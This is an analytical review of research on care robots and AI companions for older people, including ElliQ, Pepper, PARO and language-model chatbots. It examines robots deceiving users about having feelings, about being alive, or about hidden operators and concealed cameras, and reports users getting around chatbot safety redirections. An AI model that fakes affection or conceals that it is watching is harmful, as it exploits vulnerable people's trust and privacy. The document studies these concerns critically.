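The Associated Press report *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes a single case, in which a New Hampshire couple went looking for a robot themselves. Brenda and Brian Marquis are both 59, younger than most people in eldercare studies. Brian has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him and had struggled to find enough paid carers. She wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, to ask about robot dogs.

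She got a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 instead, which the couple call Robbie. It rolls into the living room several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise now and tells him to answer yes or no. If he says yes, it plays a video and he follows the exercises. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

Brenda had more say than many carers do, because she identified the problem and looked for help. Brian's choice is narrower but real, since the robot asks before it starts. He also does the exercise himself, so the robot supports his physical abilities while taking over the remembering. The report can't show whether he would exercise unprompted if Robbie were gone, or whether he would have done so before it came. Begum's stated aim is to reduce the burden on carers, so Brenda's workload would be a fairer test of that than Brian's skills.

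### When devices fail or go away

The Marquises turned to robots after their second service dog died, so they already knew what it was like to lose a helper. They could lose Robbie too, because the university laboratory that runs the project depends on temporary grant funding from the National Institute on Aging.

There seems to be very little research on older people whose companion robot has broken down for good or whose maker has stopped supporting it. The Hyodol doll, for example, uses ChatGPT for conversation, so it relies on another company's software as well as its own maker. Users could also lose the doll if a local authority that rents it cut the budget. Even if they kept it, a software update could change its manner, which might upset someone who thought of it as a grandchild.

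Many participants in the Singapore sensor study asked whether they could keep the system permanently, which is a weak clue about dependence. They evidently expected to miss it, but asking to keep something useful isn't a sign of harm. Expecting to miss a device is also much less serious than the decline Schulz saw after his student visitors stopped coming. It would have been easy to phone participants a month after the sensors were removed and ask whether they were sleeping worse or going out less.

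Some device failures are hard to notice. In the ATTILA study, Lauren Smith used a tablet app to monitor her father Christopher, who had mild dementia and lived in another county. The app showed a lot of movement in his living room, so she believed he was often up and moving around. Lariviere hardly ever saw him leave his chair. On the fifth visit, Lariviere and Lauren watched the dog jump onto the couch in front of the sensor, and Lauren began to wonder how much of the recorded movement had been her father's.

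The system had worked as designed but had misled Lauren, apparently for months. Carers can also become dependent on a device. Without the app, she might have asked her father more often what he had done that day, or asked a neighbour to look in. A family that stops checking for itself may not find out that the device is wrong until something serious happens.

### How far nine households can go

Watching a household closely can establish that something happens and how. Mark Clyde told Lariviere why he stopped visiting at weekends, and his explanation is better evidence of the mechanism than a statistical link between alarms and fewer visits would be. Observation can also show who controls a device. A form would list William Anansi as the tracker's user, but it took an afternoon with his daughter to see that she was the one using it.

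Observing devices in daily use can't show how often such changes happen. In one of the nine households Lariviere and colleagues studied, a carer visited less after an alarm arrived. Even if the nine had been a random sample of homes with telecare, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.3% to 48%. They weren't a random sample, because Lariviere deliberately chose households that differed from one another. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have cut back their visits, gone out less or stopped cooking without any new equipment.

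Researchers running a trial could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply by asking every family, with and without the device, how often they visit their older relative. They could also ask families with the device who chose it and whether the relative has ever tried to switch it off.

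## Deception by robots: arguments, experiments and surveys

The Hyodol doll tells its users that it loves them, which isn't true. A user is deceived only if she believes it, and whether it harms her is a separate question. Philosophers have argued about both since the first robot dogs went on sale, mostly without evidence about what older people believe. Researchers have since collected some evidence, but nearly all of it comes from people without dementia, who are probably the hardest to fool.

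### Three false beliefs

A robot can mislead someone about whether it is alive or human, whether it has feelings, and whether a person is operating it or watching through it. A care-home resident who saves fish from her lunch for the robot seal probably thinks it is a real animal. Her neighbour may know that it is a machine but believe that it gets lonely at night. A man who undresses in front of a talking robot may know that it is a machine without feelings but not that someone in an office can see him.

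Correcting one of these beliefs needn't correct the others. If a carer told the man "it's only a robot", he would be even less likely to suspect that anyone was watching. The people in Tokyo who tried BOCCO emo seem to have known that human operators wrote its replies, so the operators didn't deceive them, whatever these users believed about the robot's feelings.

The harms differ too. Someone who thinks a robot has feelings may put its supposed needs before her own, for instance by turning down a weekend with her sister to avoid leaving it alone. Someone who doesn't know that a person is operating the robot loses privacy without being able to object.

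Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, distinguish deliberate deception from unintentional deception, in which a robot's looks or behaviour raise expectations that its makers did not foresee. They also treat deception as a matter of degree. People readily attribute human traits to objects (anthropomorphism). *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* gives the example of Amazon's Alexa, which many users treat as female because of its name and voice, though it has no body. Making a robot look like a machine therefore won't prevent every false belief about it.

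### The argument against comforting illusions

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against companion robots. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, was responding to the marketing of AIBO, which promised buyers a companion with "real emotions". Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, extended the argument to robots in the care of older people generally. It goes roughly like this:

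1. Robots imitate affection but don't feel it.
2. A person who feels loved by a robot must therefore hold a false belief about it, consciously or not.
3. People want to be loved, and not only to believe that they are.
4. Comfort that rests on the false belief doesn't give them what they want. It may leave them worse off, because people who are wrong about what they have can't easily go after what they lack.
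5. Anyone who sets out to create the belief treats the person as an object to manage, even if the aim is to make them happy.

Sparrow adapts a well-known thought experiment to show that people want more than pleasant beliefs. A family connects its bedridden grandparents to a virtual-reality machine. The grandparents are delighted and think they are going to parties, dancing and skiing, but they are actually lying in a drab room and see hardly anyone. Few people would think the family had treated them well, and Sparrow believes this holds even if the grandparents learn the truth and choose to stay connected.

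The machine takes over the grandparents' whole life, though, whereas a robot seal takes up part of an afternoon. Someone could consistently object to an entirely illusory life and still see no harm in a small illusion, particularly if the resident's daughter keeps visiting. The Sparrows doubt that visits and staff time would stay the same once robots were available, but that objection would apply even if nobody were deceived.

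Sparrow doesn't blame users much. He thinks people have a weak duty to see the world as it is, and he calls love for a robot sentimental. His more serious criticism is of designers and sellers who intend to deceive people, or who can foresee that they will. He doesn't object to giving an ageing relative a robot dog for entertainment, like a television.

Critics can dispute the argument's factual premise by showing that people enjoy a robot's affection without believing it is real. They can also dispute its value judgment by arguing that comfort is worth having even when it rests on a mistaken belief.

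### Willing make-believe

Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016), rejects the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental. The paper draws on philosophers' work on emotions about fiction, such as the sadness of people who cry at films without believing that anyone has died. On this view, a man can be fond of a robot dog in much the same way as he is fond of a character in a long-running series, without being confused about what it is.

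The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* (2004) describes an owner, Ms Boutchia, who put her robot dog, Lila, up for sale but felt guilty and kept it when a buyer turned up with $850. She said she realised intellectually that robot dogs have no feelings, but she had become protective of them.

Sparrow anticipated people like her. He accepts that most users consciously know that their pet is a robot, but concludes that if they really love it as they would love an animal, they must subconsciously believe that it is one. This is hard to test, because a user's denial can't count against a subconscious belief. Testing it would require independent evidence, such as the user leaving food out for the robot or cutting short a holiday for its sake. Boutchia's refusal to sell Lila might be such evidence, but people also refuse to sell a parent's old watch, and Sparrow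 accepts that attachment to such objects can be reasonable because of the memories associated with them.

The Australian PARO trial provides indirect evidence about deception. Residents with dementia seemed about as happy with the robotic seal switched off as with it working, so most of their pleasure can't have come from its simulated affection. It might still have come from a false belief, since someone with severe dementia could take a motionless plush toy for a sleeping animal.

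### Comfort in advanced dementia

The claim that comfort from an illusion has no value is hardest to defend when the person has advanced dementia. The Sparrows argue that false beliefs get in the way of what people want, but a woman with advanced dementia may no longer have plans that the truth would help her carry out, and she may forget any correction within minutes. If stroking a robot seal calms her when she is frightened, that calm seems to have real value. Taking the seal away on principle would deprive her of it without giving her a friend.

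Doctors have also long accepted some well-meant deception. Van Maris and colleagues mention placebos, which can help patients who believe they are getting an active drug.

The Sparrows could reply that the woman spent eighty years wanting people to be honest with her, and that this wish still matters now that she is ill. Most people would object to relatives mocking them in their last years, even if they would never notice. If mockery can wrong someone who is unaware of it, perhaps deception can too.

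Professionals disagree along similar lines. For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019), Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues interviewed 20 people in Switzerland, Germany and Italy, mostly doctors and neuropsychologists who work with dementia. One doctor felt that using robots meant deceiving people, and saw this as a matter of dignity. The doctor didn't mind a person with dementia having a stuffed toy, but thought that staff present PARO as something else. Another interviewee, who had seen robot cats purr, saw no ethical problem with them. This person argued that nobody would say a small child playing with a toy car was being betrayed, and that the main thing was that people felt comfortable, as long as robots didn't replace human company.

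The comparison with a toy car doesn't really address the doctor's worry about how staff present the robot, which is something they can change. A child with a toy car usually knows that it is a toy, and nobody has told him otherwise. A carer who puts the seal on the table without comment may be taking advantage of a resident's mistake, but one who says "he's missed you" is helping to cause the mistake.

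### Deception as one cost among several

Comparing residents to small children raises another objection, that giving adults robot pets treats them as infants. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who have written widely on robots in care, consider this alongside deception. According to van Maris and colleagues' summary, the Sharkeys think care robots deceive people because the robots' social behaviour often doesn't match their abilities. They also worry about privacy, loss of control and reduced human contact, but point out that a robot can ease isolation and give people something to talk about with each other. The Sharkeys weigh deception against such benefits, whereas the Sparrows think it cancels most of the benefits.

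The objection that such robots infantilise older people doesn't depend on any false belief. A retired judge who knows that a robot seal is a machine may still feel insulted when someone hands her one.

People who write about the subject often raise these concerns. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 publications on robots and software that coach older people about their health, and found deception among the most frequently cited risks, along with accidents, unreliability and social isolation. This shows how often authors worry about deception, which may be quite different from how often it happens.

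In 2014 Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed judging robot carers by six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They gave autonomy priority when the values conflict. On this approach, an older woman who understands what a companion robot is and wants one should be free to have it, even if a philosopher finds her affection for it sentimental. Deception would be wrong mainly because it interferes with her choice. For example, she might choose to stay in every evening because she falsely believes the robot would be sad without her.

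Sorell and Draper had in mind older people who can make their own decisions, so their framework gives less guidance about advanced dementia. Sparrow's later paper, *Robots in aged care*, is still sceptical but cites Sorell and Draper on the need for realism about what robots can do. At least part of the disagreement is therefore about values, not the technology.

The philosopher John Danaher discussed the Sparrows' vision of a robot-run care home in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He later classified robot deception into three types, based on what the robot misrepresents. A robot might mislead someone about the outside world, for instance by telling a widower that his wife is at the shops. It might appear to have a feeling or an ability that it lacks. Or it might conceal an ability it has, for instance by turning its head away while it keeps filming through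 another camera.

Danaher considers concealment the most serious form of deception, close to a betrayal. He is much less troubled by simulated feelings, which are the Sparrows' main concern. His ranking is persuasive for people with good memories. Over a year with a talking doll, they can notice that its affection never varies, but they won't learn just from living with it that a stranger can watch through its eyes. Someone with dementia may be unable to discover either fact.

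### Pepper and the Seven Wonders

Van Maris and colleagues tested whether a robot's emotional displays mislead older people and make them attached to it. They recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages and analysed results from 14, aged 61 to 90. Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which the talking humanoid Pepper taught them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

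Ten participants had four sessions with an emotive version of Pepper and four with a neutral one, some starting with the emotive version and others with the neutral. The other four participants, the control group, had only the neutral version. The emotive Pepper simulated happiness by speaking faster, in a higher voice, and making larger gestures, and sadness by lowering its head and speaking slowly. The researchers deliberately kept these displays mild. Both versions seem to have used the same script, in which Pepper said it was sorry to hear that if someone described a bad experience on a trip to Greece, so even the neutral robot expressed sympathy it didn't have.

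The researchers measured deception indirectly. If people rated the emotive robot as more intelligent or more of a social being, this might mean that its behaviour had misled them. The ten people who met both versions gave them similar ratings on every scale. Compared with the control group, they did see Pepper as more of a social being, but only just significantly (p = 0.046), and the questionnaires had 13 scales. If the scales were independent and the robot's behaviour made no difference, the probability of at least one such result would be:

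1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

So a finding like this would occur by chance about half the time. Comparing the two versions in the same ten people is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how they differed from four others. But anyone who met the emotive robot first may have carried that impression over to the neutral one.

Attachment was low in five people, medium in seven and high in two. It didn't grow over the four weeks, although van Maris and colleagues had expected it to. They first measured it after the fourth session, so they would have missed any growth before then. The two highly attached people, who had both interacted with the emotive version of the robot, had reached that level after at most 32 minutes with it and stayed there. With only 14 participants, the true share of highly attached people could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

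Four participants said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had low attachment scores. They may have been thinking of the visits as a whole, or of the experimenter, much as Schulz's residents may have missed his students.

At the end, the experimenter explained what emotional deception means and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Eleven people said no, generally because they knew it was a machine. The question can't identify everyone who was fooled, since a person who believed Pepper had feelings would also say no. Three people said yes, and all three found it acceptable, because a robot without emotions would have been too machine-like to be pleasant.

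Those three included the two highly attached participants. This counts against the claim that people must be deluded to care about a robot, because both agreed that its emotions were only a display. But they had filled in the attachment questionnaire before the experimenter raised the subject, and perhaps they had never thought about it until then. Repeating the questionnaire a week later would have shown whether they were still attached.

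Speech recognition was unreliable, so the experimenter also acted as a partly hidden operator, sitting in the next room or behind the participant and prompting Pepper to continue at the right moments. None of the five interview questions covered whether participants had realised this.

The results are mildly reassuring about short lessons from a robot, but they offer little evidence about the effects of a doll that tells someone who lives alone every day that it loves them. Participants spent about an hour with Pepper in total, and 13 of the 14 had a partner and said they weren't lonely.

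### A survey about robots that pass for human

In 2006 the Sparrows proposed a test in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics, then vote on whether they wanted robots in care, with better-funded human care among the options. The Sparrows predicted that the group would reject most of the proposed uses.

An online survey comes closest so far to answering the question of deception. For *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (2023), Berridge, Zhou and colleagues wrote to 2,434 American volunteers in June 2020 and analysed replies from 825 of them, whose average age was 64. Respondents said how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main support person let them believe an artificial companion was a real human.

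| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Overall, 69.3% were uncomfortable. The question covered only a carer who lets someone go on believing that a companion is human. People might be much less uncomfortable with a robot seal, or much more uncomfortable with a carer who actively lied.

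After adjustment for other characteristics, women were less comfortable than men, and people who were highly confident with computers had about twice the odds of being more comfortable. Since 84% of the sample were highly confident, older Americans in general may be even less comfortable than this sample. However, the sample was also 95% white and unusually well educated, which could have shifted the results in either direction. People who reported memory problems answered much like everyone else.

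Most respondents (68.7%) also thought a talking companion wouldn't make them feel less lonely. They could be wrong, as the Tokyo trial found a small fall in loneliness, though people wrote the robot's replies in that trial.

At the end of the survey, 315 people added comments. The most common concern, raised by 45 of them, was privacy and excessive monitoring, which is closer to Danaher's worry about concealment than to the Sparrows' about false affection. Another 23 raised ethical objections such as deception, and one called the companions an "illusion of intimacy without actual intimacy". Sixteen expected that they would have no opinion or wouldn't care if they had dementia, and others said they couldn't tell how they would feel.

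As those last comments suggest, the survey's main weakness is that it records what healthy people think about a future self whose wishes may differ. Still, people's views about their own future deserve some weight, and those views vary. Most people would mind, but nearly a third would be comfortable, so a service that assumed everyone felt the same way would be wrong about many of them.

It would help to ask people what they want while they can still decide. Most of the professionals whom Wangmo and colleagues interviewed favoured recording these wishes in advance directives about assistive technology. Interviewees added that staff should watch for agitation or discomfort later, because someone who agreed to a robot at 75 may be afraid of it at 85. They were discussing assistive devices in general, but a directive could include a line about robots that seem alive.

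### Human-likeness and Ami Chat

If older people dislike machines that pass for human, they might avoid a chatbot that seems too human. Yow Wei Quin, a psychologist at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, led a 2026 study in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked to Ami Chat, a chatbot that speaks in short, colloquial phrases and appears on screen as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. Participants then rated how human-like and genuine it seemed, how much the exchange felt like talking with a friend, and whether they would use it in daily life.

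People who saw Ami Chat as more human-like were less inclined to use it, once the researchers accounted for how close the interaction felt, according to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*. Yow interprets this to mean that people may want chatbots that interact well but don't pretend to be people.

This is a correlation and may have other explanations. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study compared people with different impressions of it, not chatbots with different designs. Someone who is already wary of AI may be quicker to notice a chatbot's human-like features and also less willing to use it. The participants also presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot, so finding it human-like doesn't mean they mistook it for a human.

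The adjustment for closeness also matters a good deal. In an earlier pilot with 32 people, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, reported coefficients of −0.65 for human-likeness and 1.30 for the closeness of the interaction. Among people who felt equally close to the chatbot, then, those who found it more human were less keen to use it. But people who find a chatbot more human probably also tend to feel closer to it. If these are standardised coefficients from a model with only these two predictors, the overall relationship is:

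Correlation of human-likeness with intention to use = −0.65 + 1.30 × correlation of human-likeness with closeness

The overall correlation between human-likeness and intention to use the chatbot is positive if human-likeness and closeness correlate above 0.5. In such a model, the correlation between human-likeness and closeness would have to be at least 0.66, because otherwise the model would explain more than 100% of the variation in intention. The overall correlation would then be at least 0.2, so people who found the chatbot more human would generally have been more willing to use it. Other predictors would change these figures, but the calculation shows how a negative adjusted result can accompany a positive overall one.

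The Asian Scientist headline *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) therefore overstates what the study can support. In an experiment by Rüth and Eifler (2026), potential users were slightly more willing to use social chatbots that looked more human. The participants weren't specifically older people, so age could explain why the two studies' findings differ, but the adjustment for closeness could too.

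The Singapore participants had a single session, and those who said they would use a chatbot may not do so. People who rated their own health as worse were keener to use Ami Chat, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with their lives. If this is true more widely, companion chatbots may appeal most to people who would find it harder to keep in mind that they are talking to a machine.

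### People with advanced dementia

None of these studies included the people most likely to take a robot for a living thing. Van Maris and colleagues excluded two residents who scored below 15 out of 30 on a cognitive test, while everyone else who took it scored at least 26. Berridge's respondents weren't living with dementia, and Wangmo and colleagues interviewed professionals. The closest evidence is an earlier study by Klamer and Allouch, cited by van Maris and colleagues. Its participants had mild cognitive impairment and gave their robot higher ratings on nearly every scale than the retirement-village residents gave Pepper. But the robot and setting were different, and mild impairment is much less severe than advanced dementia.

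People with advanced dementia can't fill in a questionnaire about deception, but their behavior can show what they believe. Observers could record whether a resident tries to feed a robotic seal, whether she worries about it after staff have put it away, and how she reacts when someone tells her plainly that it is a robot. She might get upset, or laugh and keep stroking it.

Researchers could also randomly assign care homes to different ways of introducing the seal. In some homes, staff would call it a robot every time they brought it out, and in others they would put it down without comment. If residents in both groups were equally calm and happy, staff could be honest without making residents less comfortable. If the honest introduction made the seal less comforting, families and staff would know how much comfort depended on the illusion when deciding whether to allow it.

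## Early studies of conversational AI with older people

The robots and reminder apps in most earlier trials could barely hold a conversation. PARO only makes seal noises, Pepper taught the Seven Wonders from a script, and BOCCO emo relied on people to write its replies. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can write replies without a person's help. It learns language patterns by predicting words in huge amounts of text, and can then respond to almost anything a person says or types.

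Research on these models with older people is still at an early stage. In *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models*, Johnson, Duin and colleagues (2026) found only nine studies up to May 2025, with 8 to 28 participants each and 135 in total. Most of the chatbots ran on versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The studies mainly assessed whether people liked the chatbot and could use it, and none tested whether it worked in routine care.

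### What language models change

Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, describe interviews with 18 older people whose children had left home. The interviewees used chatbots to express themselves, role-play and get informal counselling, but also to reconnect with other people. So a chatbot could either replace human company or lead to more of it.

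Many of these companions also remember what their users tell them. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, a 63-year-old woman in Maryland says her robot asks how her day was and remembers her cat's name, Una. Memory makes the conversation more personal, and it may make a companion harder to give up, since a replacement would start without that information.

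Software made unprompted suggestions before language models existed, but a reminder app usually does so at times somebody has set. Newer companions can choose both the time and the subject. Some people like this. Others have found such robots intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence, according to studies cited in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*.

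Software can now act for its user, for instance by ordering the shopping or booking a taxi, and this is the change most relevant to skill loss. Someone who is reminded about a club still has to sign up for it, but someone whose assistant signs them up gets no practice at doing so. The studies of older people described below measured mood, loneliness and opinions, and didn't test what people could still do without the AI.

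### ElliQ

ElliQ is a talking robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a small desk lamp with a tablet beside it, and its head turns and lights up when it talks. It chats, plays music and games, gives health reminders and sets up video calls. A camera and microphone help it decide when to start a conversation. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics tested it with about 200 people in 2018 and 2019 and began selling it in 2022. It costs $250 to enrol and $60 a month, according to AARP, though public agencies in several American states provide it free.

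ElliQ has limited power to act. According to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), it can keep track of medicines or tell a carer that the user feels unwell, but it can't get into financial accounts even if the user asks. A relative can suggest a goal, such as walking more, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees. Doctors and nurses connected to the system can set some goals directly. Two of the paper's authors work for the company.

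New York State announced in 2022 that it would give away more than 800 ElliQ robots. Fortune (2023) reported that over 300 people had received one by the following September. One was Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the months since without the robot. When she fell and called out, ElliQ phoned a neighbour, then her daughter in another state.

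Washington's programme started much smaller. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) describes a pilot in which the Olympic Area Agency on Aging, a local public agency, lent ElliQ to 20 older people in rural areas for a year. In 2026 the state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, began paying for ElliQ.

### Where ElliQ's figures come from

Reports on ElliQ often quote very high success rates, which come from three surveys:

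| Reported result | Who collected it | People | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% felt less lonely with the robot | Intuition Robotics and its partner organisations | 173 | None |
| "95% reduction in loneliness" | New York State Office for the Aging | 107 | None reported |
| 95% felt less lonely | Olympic Area Agency on Aging | 20 chosen at the start | None reported |

The first figure is the best documented. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had used the robot for at least 30 days. The company's chief executive is a co-author. Of the 278 users approached, 173 replied, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. Those who replied had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't. If none of the people who didn't reply felt less lonely, the share of all 278 users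 who did would be about 50%.

ElliQ asked the survey questions itself, so users who were fond of the robot may not have wanted to tell it that it hadn't helped. Users also judged the robot's effect themselves, so the survey can't show how lonely they would have been without it. Only 56% agreed that ElliQ helped them connect with other people, which was one of its main purposes.

In WAMC (2023), the acting head of the New York state agency said the programme had brought a 95% reduction in loneliness. That figure is almost certainly the share of users who said they felt less lonely, and each of them might have felt only slightly better. Some of the 107 people were also in the company's survey, so the two results aren't independent. WAMC also reports that the programme screened people for a good match, so the result may not apply to older people in general.

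The Washington figures come from BriefGlance's *Washington Taps AI Companion to Bolster At-Home Medicaid Care*, which summarises the local agency's report. If all 20 original participants answered, 95% means 19 people, and the confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. Participants also interacted with ElliQ an average of 60 times a day, or about once every 15 minutes over 16 waking hours, although under its code of ethics the company is supposed to limit how often ElliQ starts a conversation. Such heavy use is a good reason to ask how people cope when the robot is away, though it isn't the same as emotional dependence.

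These surveys are good evidence that many people who keep an ElliQ like having it, but weak evidence that it reduces loneliness, and Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials. The respondents also seem to have used a version that relied less on language models than today's, since the only generative AI in ElliQ that the 2024 paper mentions is a new painting feature.

### Two pilot studies

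*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, Nygren and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people would accept a language-model robot, but not whether it worked. In London, 17 older people tried the robot in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment had it at home for a week. Both groups could see its value for lonely people, but they complained about its slow replies and the timing of its turn-taking, and wanted to control it themselves. Some worried that it would replace human contact.

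The team then built a faster version on a newer model, GPT-4o. According to Zhang and Qin, people found it easier to use and more natural to talk to, but rated its companionship about the same as before.

In *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults*, Palace, Sachemechian and Shams (2025) tested an AI companion that talked to people by phone. They approached 33 residents, mostly in nursing and assisted-living facilities, and enrolled 28, of whom 23 completed assessments four weeks apart. Zhang and Qin report that depression and anxiety fell, particularly among people with the worst symptoms at the start, but the study didn't establish an effect on loneliness.

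Some of the fall may be extreme scores moving back towards the average. Some residents may also have been recovering from a hospital stay, which would have lifted their mood without the calls. Crediting the calls with the improvement would require a comparison group. The study does show that most residents who agreed to take part would stay with such a service for a month.

### Before-and-after results and controlled trials

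Pooled results look much better when studies have no control group. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of talking robots, voice assistants and chatbots. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) between the start and end of the studies, but the analysis included only people who had the device. None of the studies used assessors who were unaware of who had it. Only one of the 17 studies in the wider review involved a language model.

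Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, analysed only randomised trials. They found a small improvement in depression across seven trials (−0.25, interval −0.48 to −0.02, where a negative number favours the technology). Only three trials measured loneliness. Their average effect was −0.67, which would be fairly large, but the interval runs from −2.57 to 1.23.

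The interval is so wide partly because Gou and colleagues used a cautious method suited to very few trials. The usual method would give roughly −1.5 to 0.2, which still includes zero. The three trials also have little to do with language models. One is the Pepper trial with 33 care-home residents, and another used a companion robot in weekly group sessions. In the third, both groups had a voice assistant that talked to them twice a day, so the trial compared two versions of the same service.

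Controlled studies from 2026 had mixed results. Zhang and Qin describe a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the group with the robot. In an eight-week experiment with 110 people living alone, those who felt a stronger social presence from a dementia-prevention chatbot became more resilient in their relationships, but there was no significant effect on isolation. A third study followed 120 people for three months and found that loneliness and anxiety fell with a voice chatbot, but this was a change over time, so it has the same weakness as the earlier before-and-after results.

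### Telling tales in front of the family

People may welcome an AI companion's company but object to its interference. For *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 residents aged 70 to 94 at an American independent-living facility. Nineteen came to the session about AI companions, where they talked to two prototypes and discussed drawings of situations that might arise after longer use.

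In one drawing, the companion remarks in front of a woman's visiting family that she hasn't been to a community event for over a week. A resident called this "tattling" and said people hadn't moved there to report to their families. In another, the companion warns a woman against eating a slice of cake because she is prediabetic. Some residents thought a health reminder would be useful if the user had asked for it, but they didn't want anyone else to hear it.

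The researchers also asked whether the companion should go further and sign people up for events or order healthy groceries. Most residents rejected features that bypassed their own decisions. One said older people need "to be challenged to make decisions and to be expected to". Another thought a companion would stop people learning for themselves, which is the worry about skill loss. The residents were more relaxed about a prototype that dropped its meal suggestion when a volunteer turned it down, and only advised a smaller portion.

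The residents all came from one well-educated community and were reacting to short demonstrations and imagined scenes. Someone who finds shopping exhausting might be glad to have a companion order her groceries, and she would still be directing her own life if she had asked it to. The residents objected to a companion that does such things without being asked.

### When a chatbot stops listening

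Chatbot companies often program their systems to refuse, change the subject or suggest other sources of help when a conversation seems risky. In *Designing with Tensions*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who already used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for emotional support, and asked what it is like to receive these responses. The researchers recruited them through a community organisation, and a third of them lived alone.

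Many turned to a chatbot when they felt they couldn't turn to anyone else. Several used one at night because their friends were asleep. A 77-year-old woman didn't want to complain to her son in case he thought she was nagging. At least at those moments, the chatbot wasn't replacing a conversation with a person, although people who always have one available may become less willing to wake a friend.

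Some participants took it badly when the chatbot suggested talking to friends instead. One woman described "a feeling of rejection". A 50-year-old man said that being sent elsewhere meant the AI was controlling him. A third disliked that a warm reply could end with a reminder that it came from a mere machine. People also got around the limits by rephrasing the question or switching to another chatbot.

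The most worrying comment came from a 76-year-old woman who lived alone. She said she thought she would have a breakdown if AI were her only option and it refused to help any more. This is close to the definition of emotional dependence, though she was describing a hypothetical situation.

Participants still accepted that chatbots need limits. One woman thought it was reasonable for a chatbot to refuse to give medical advice, and another participant saw a case for firm limits on criminal matters. Participants mostly wanted a say in how an emotional conversation ended, for example by choosing whether to carry on. Shi and colleagues recommend giving users that choice when the risk is low, but warn that longer conversations could deepen reliance or delay professional help. They say a credible risk of harm still justifies an interruption.

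The interviews show that a safety measure can cause distress. They can't show how often this happens or whether the interruptions were justified, because the researchers relied on what people remembered. A suggestion to ring a friend might feel like rejection at midnight and still lead to a useful phone call the next day, but the researchers didn't count such calls.

### Two trials with other populations

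Larger trials have not focused specifically on older people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 adults used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

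The trial is best known for finding that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it. For example, someone who quarrels with a friend in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also finish the month lonelier. Measuring loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this problem, because the quarrel happened later.

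Random assignment had smaller and more mixed effects. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, although this advantage faded among heavy users. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people lonelier.

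In a 2026 trial with 296 students, texting a stranger reduced loneliness, but texting a chatbot did not. Because the trial assigned students at random, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. It suggests that replies from a person, even a stranger, offer something that a chatbot's replies don't, but it doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely.

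Schulz's study of student visits showed that company from a stranger can also help older people, at least while the visits continue. A service that can arrange regular phone calls from a volunteer should therefore not assume that a chatbot would help as much.

### Age, bereavement and isolation

A lonely student usually has hundreds of possible friends nearby, and a stranger's texts could start a friendship. An 85-year-old who can't easily leave the house has fewer chances to follow up a pleasant exchange. At midnight, her choice may be between a chatbot and nobody, and the student trial did not set out to compare those two.

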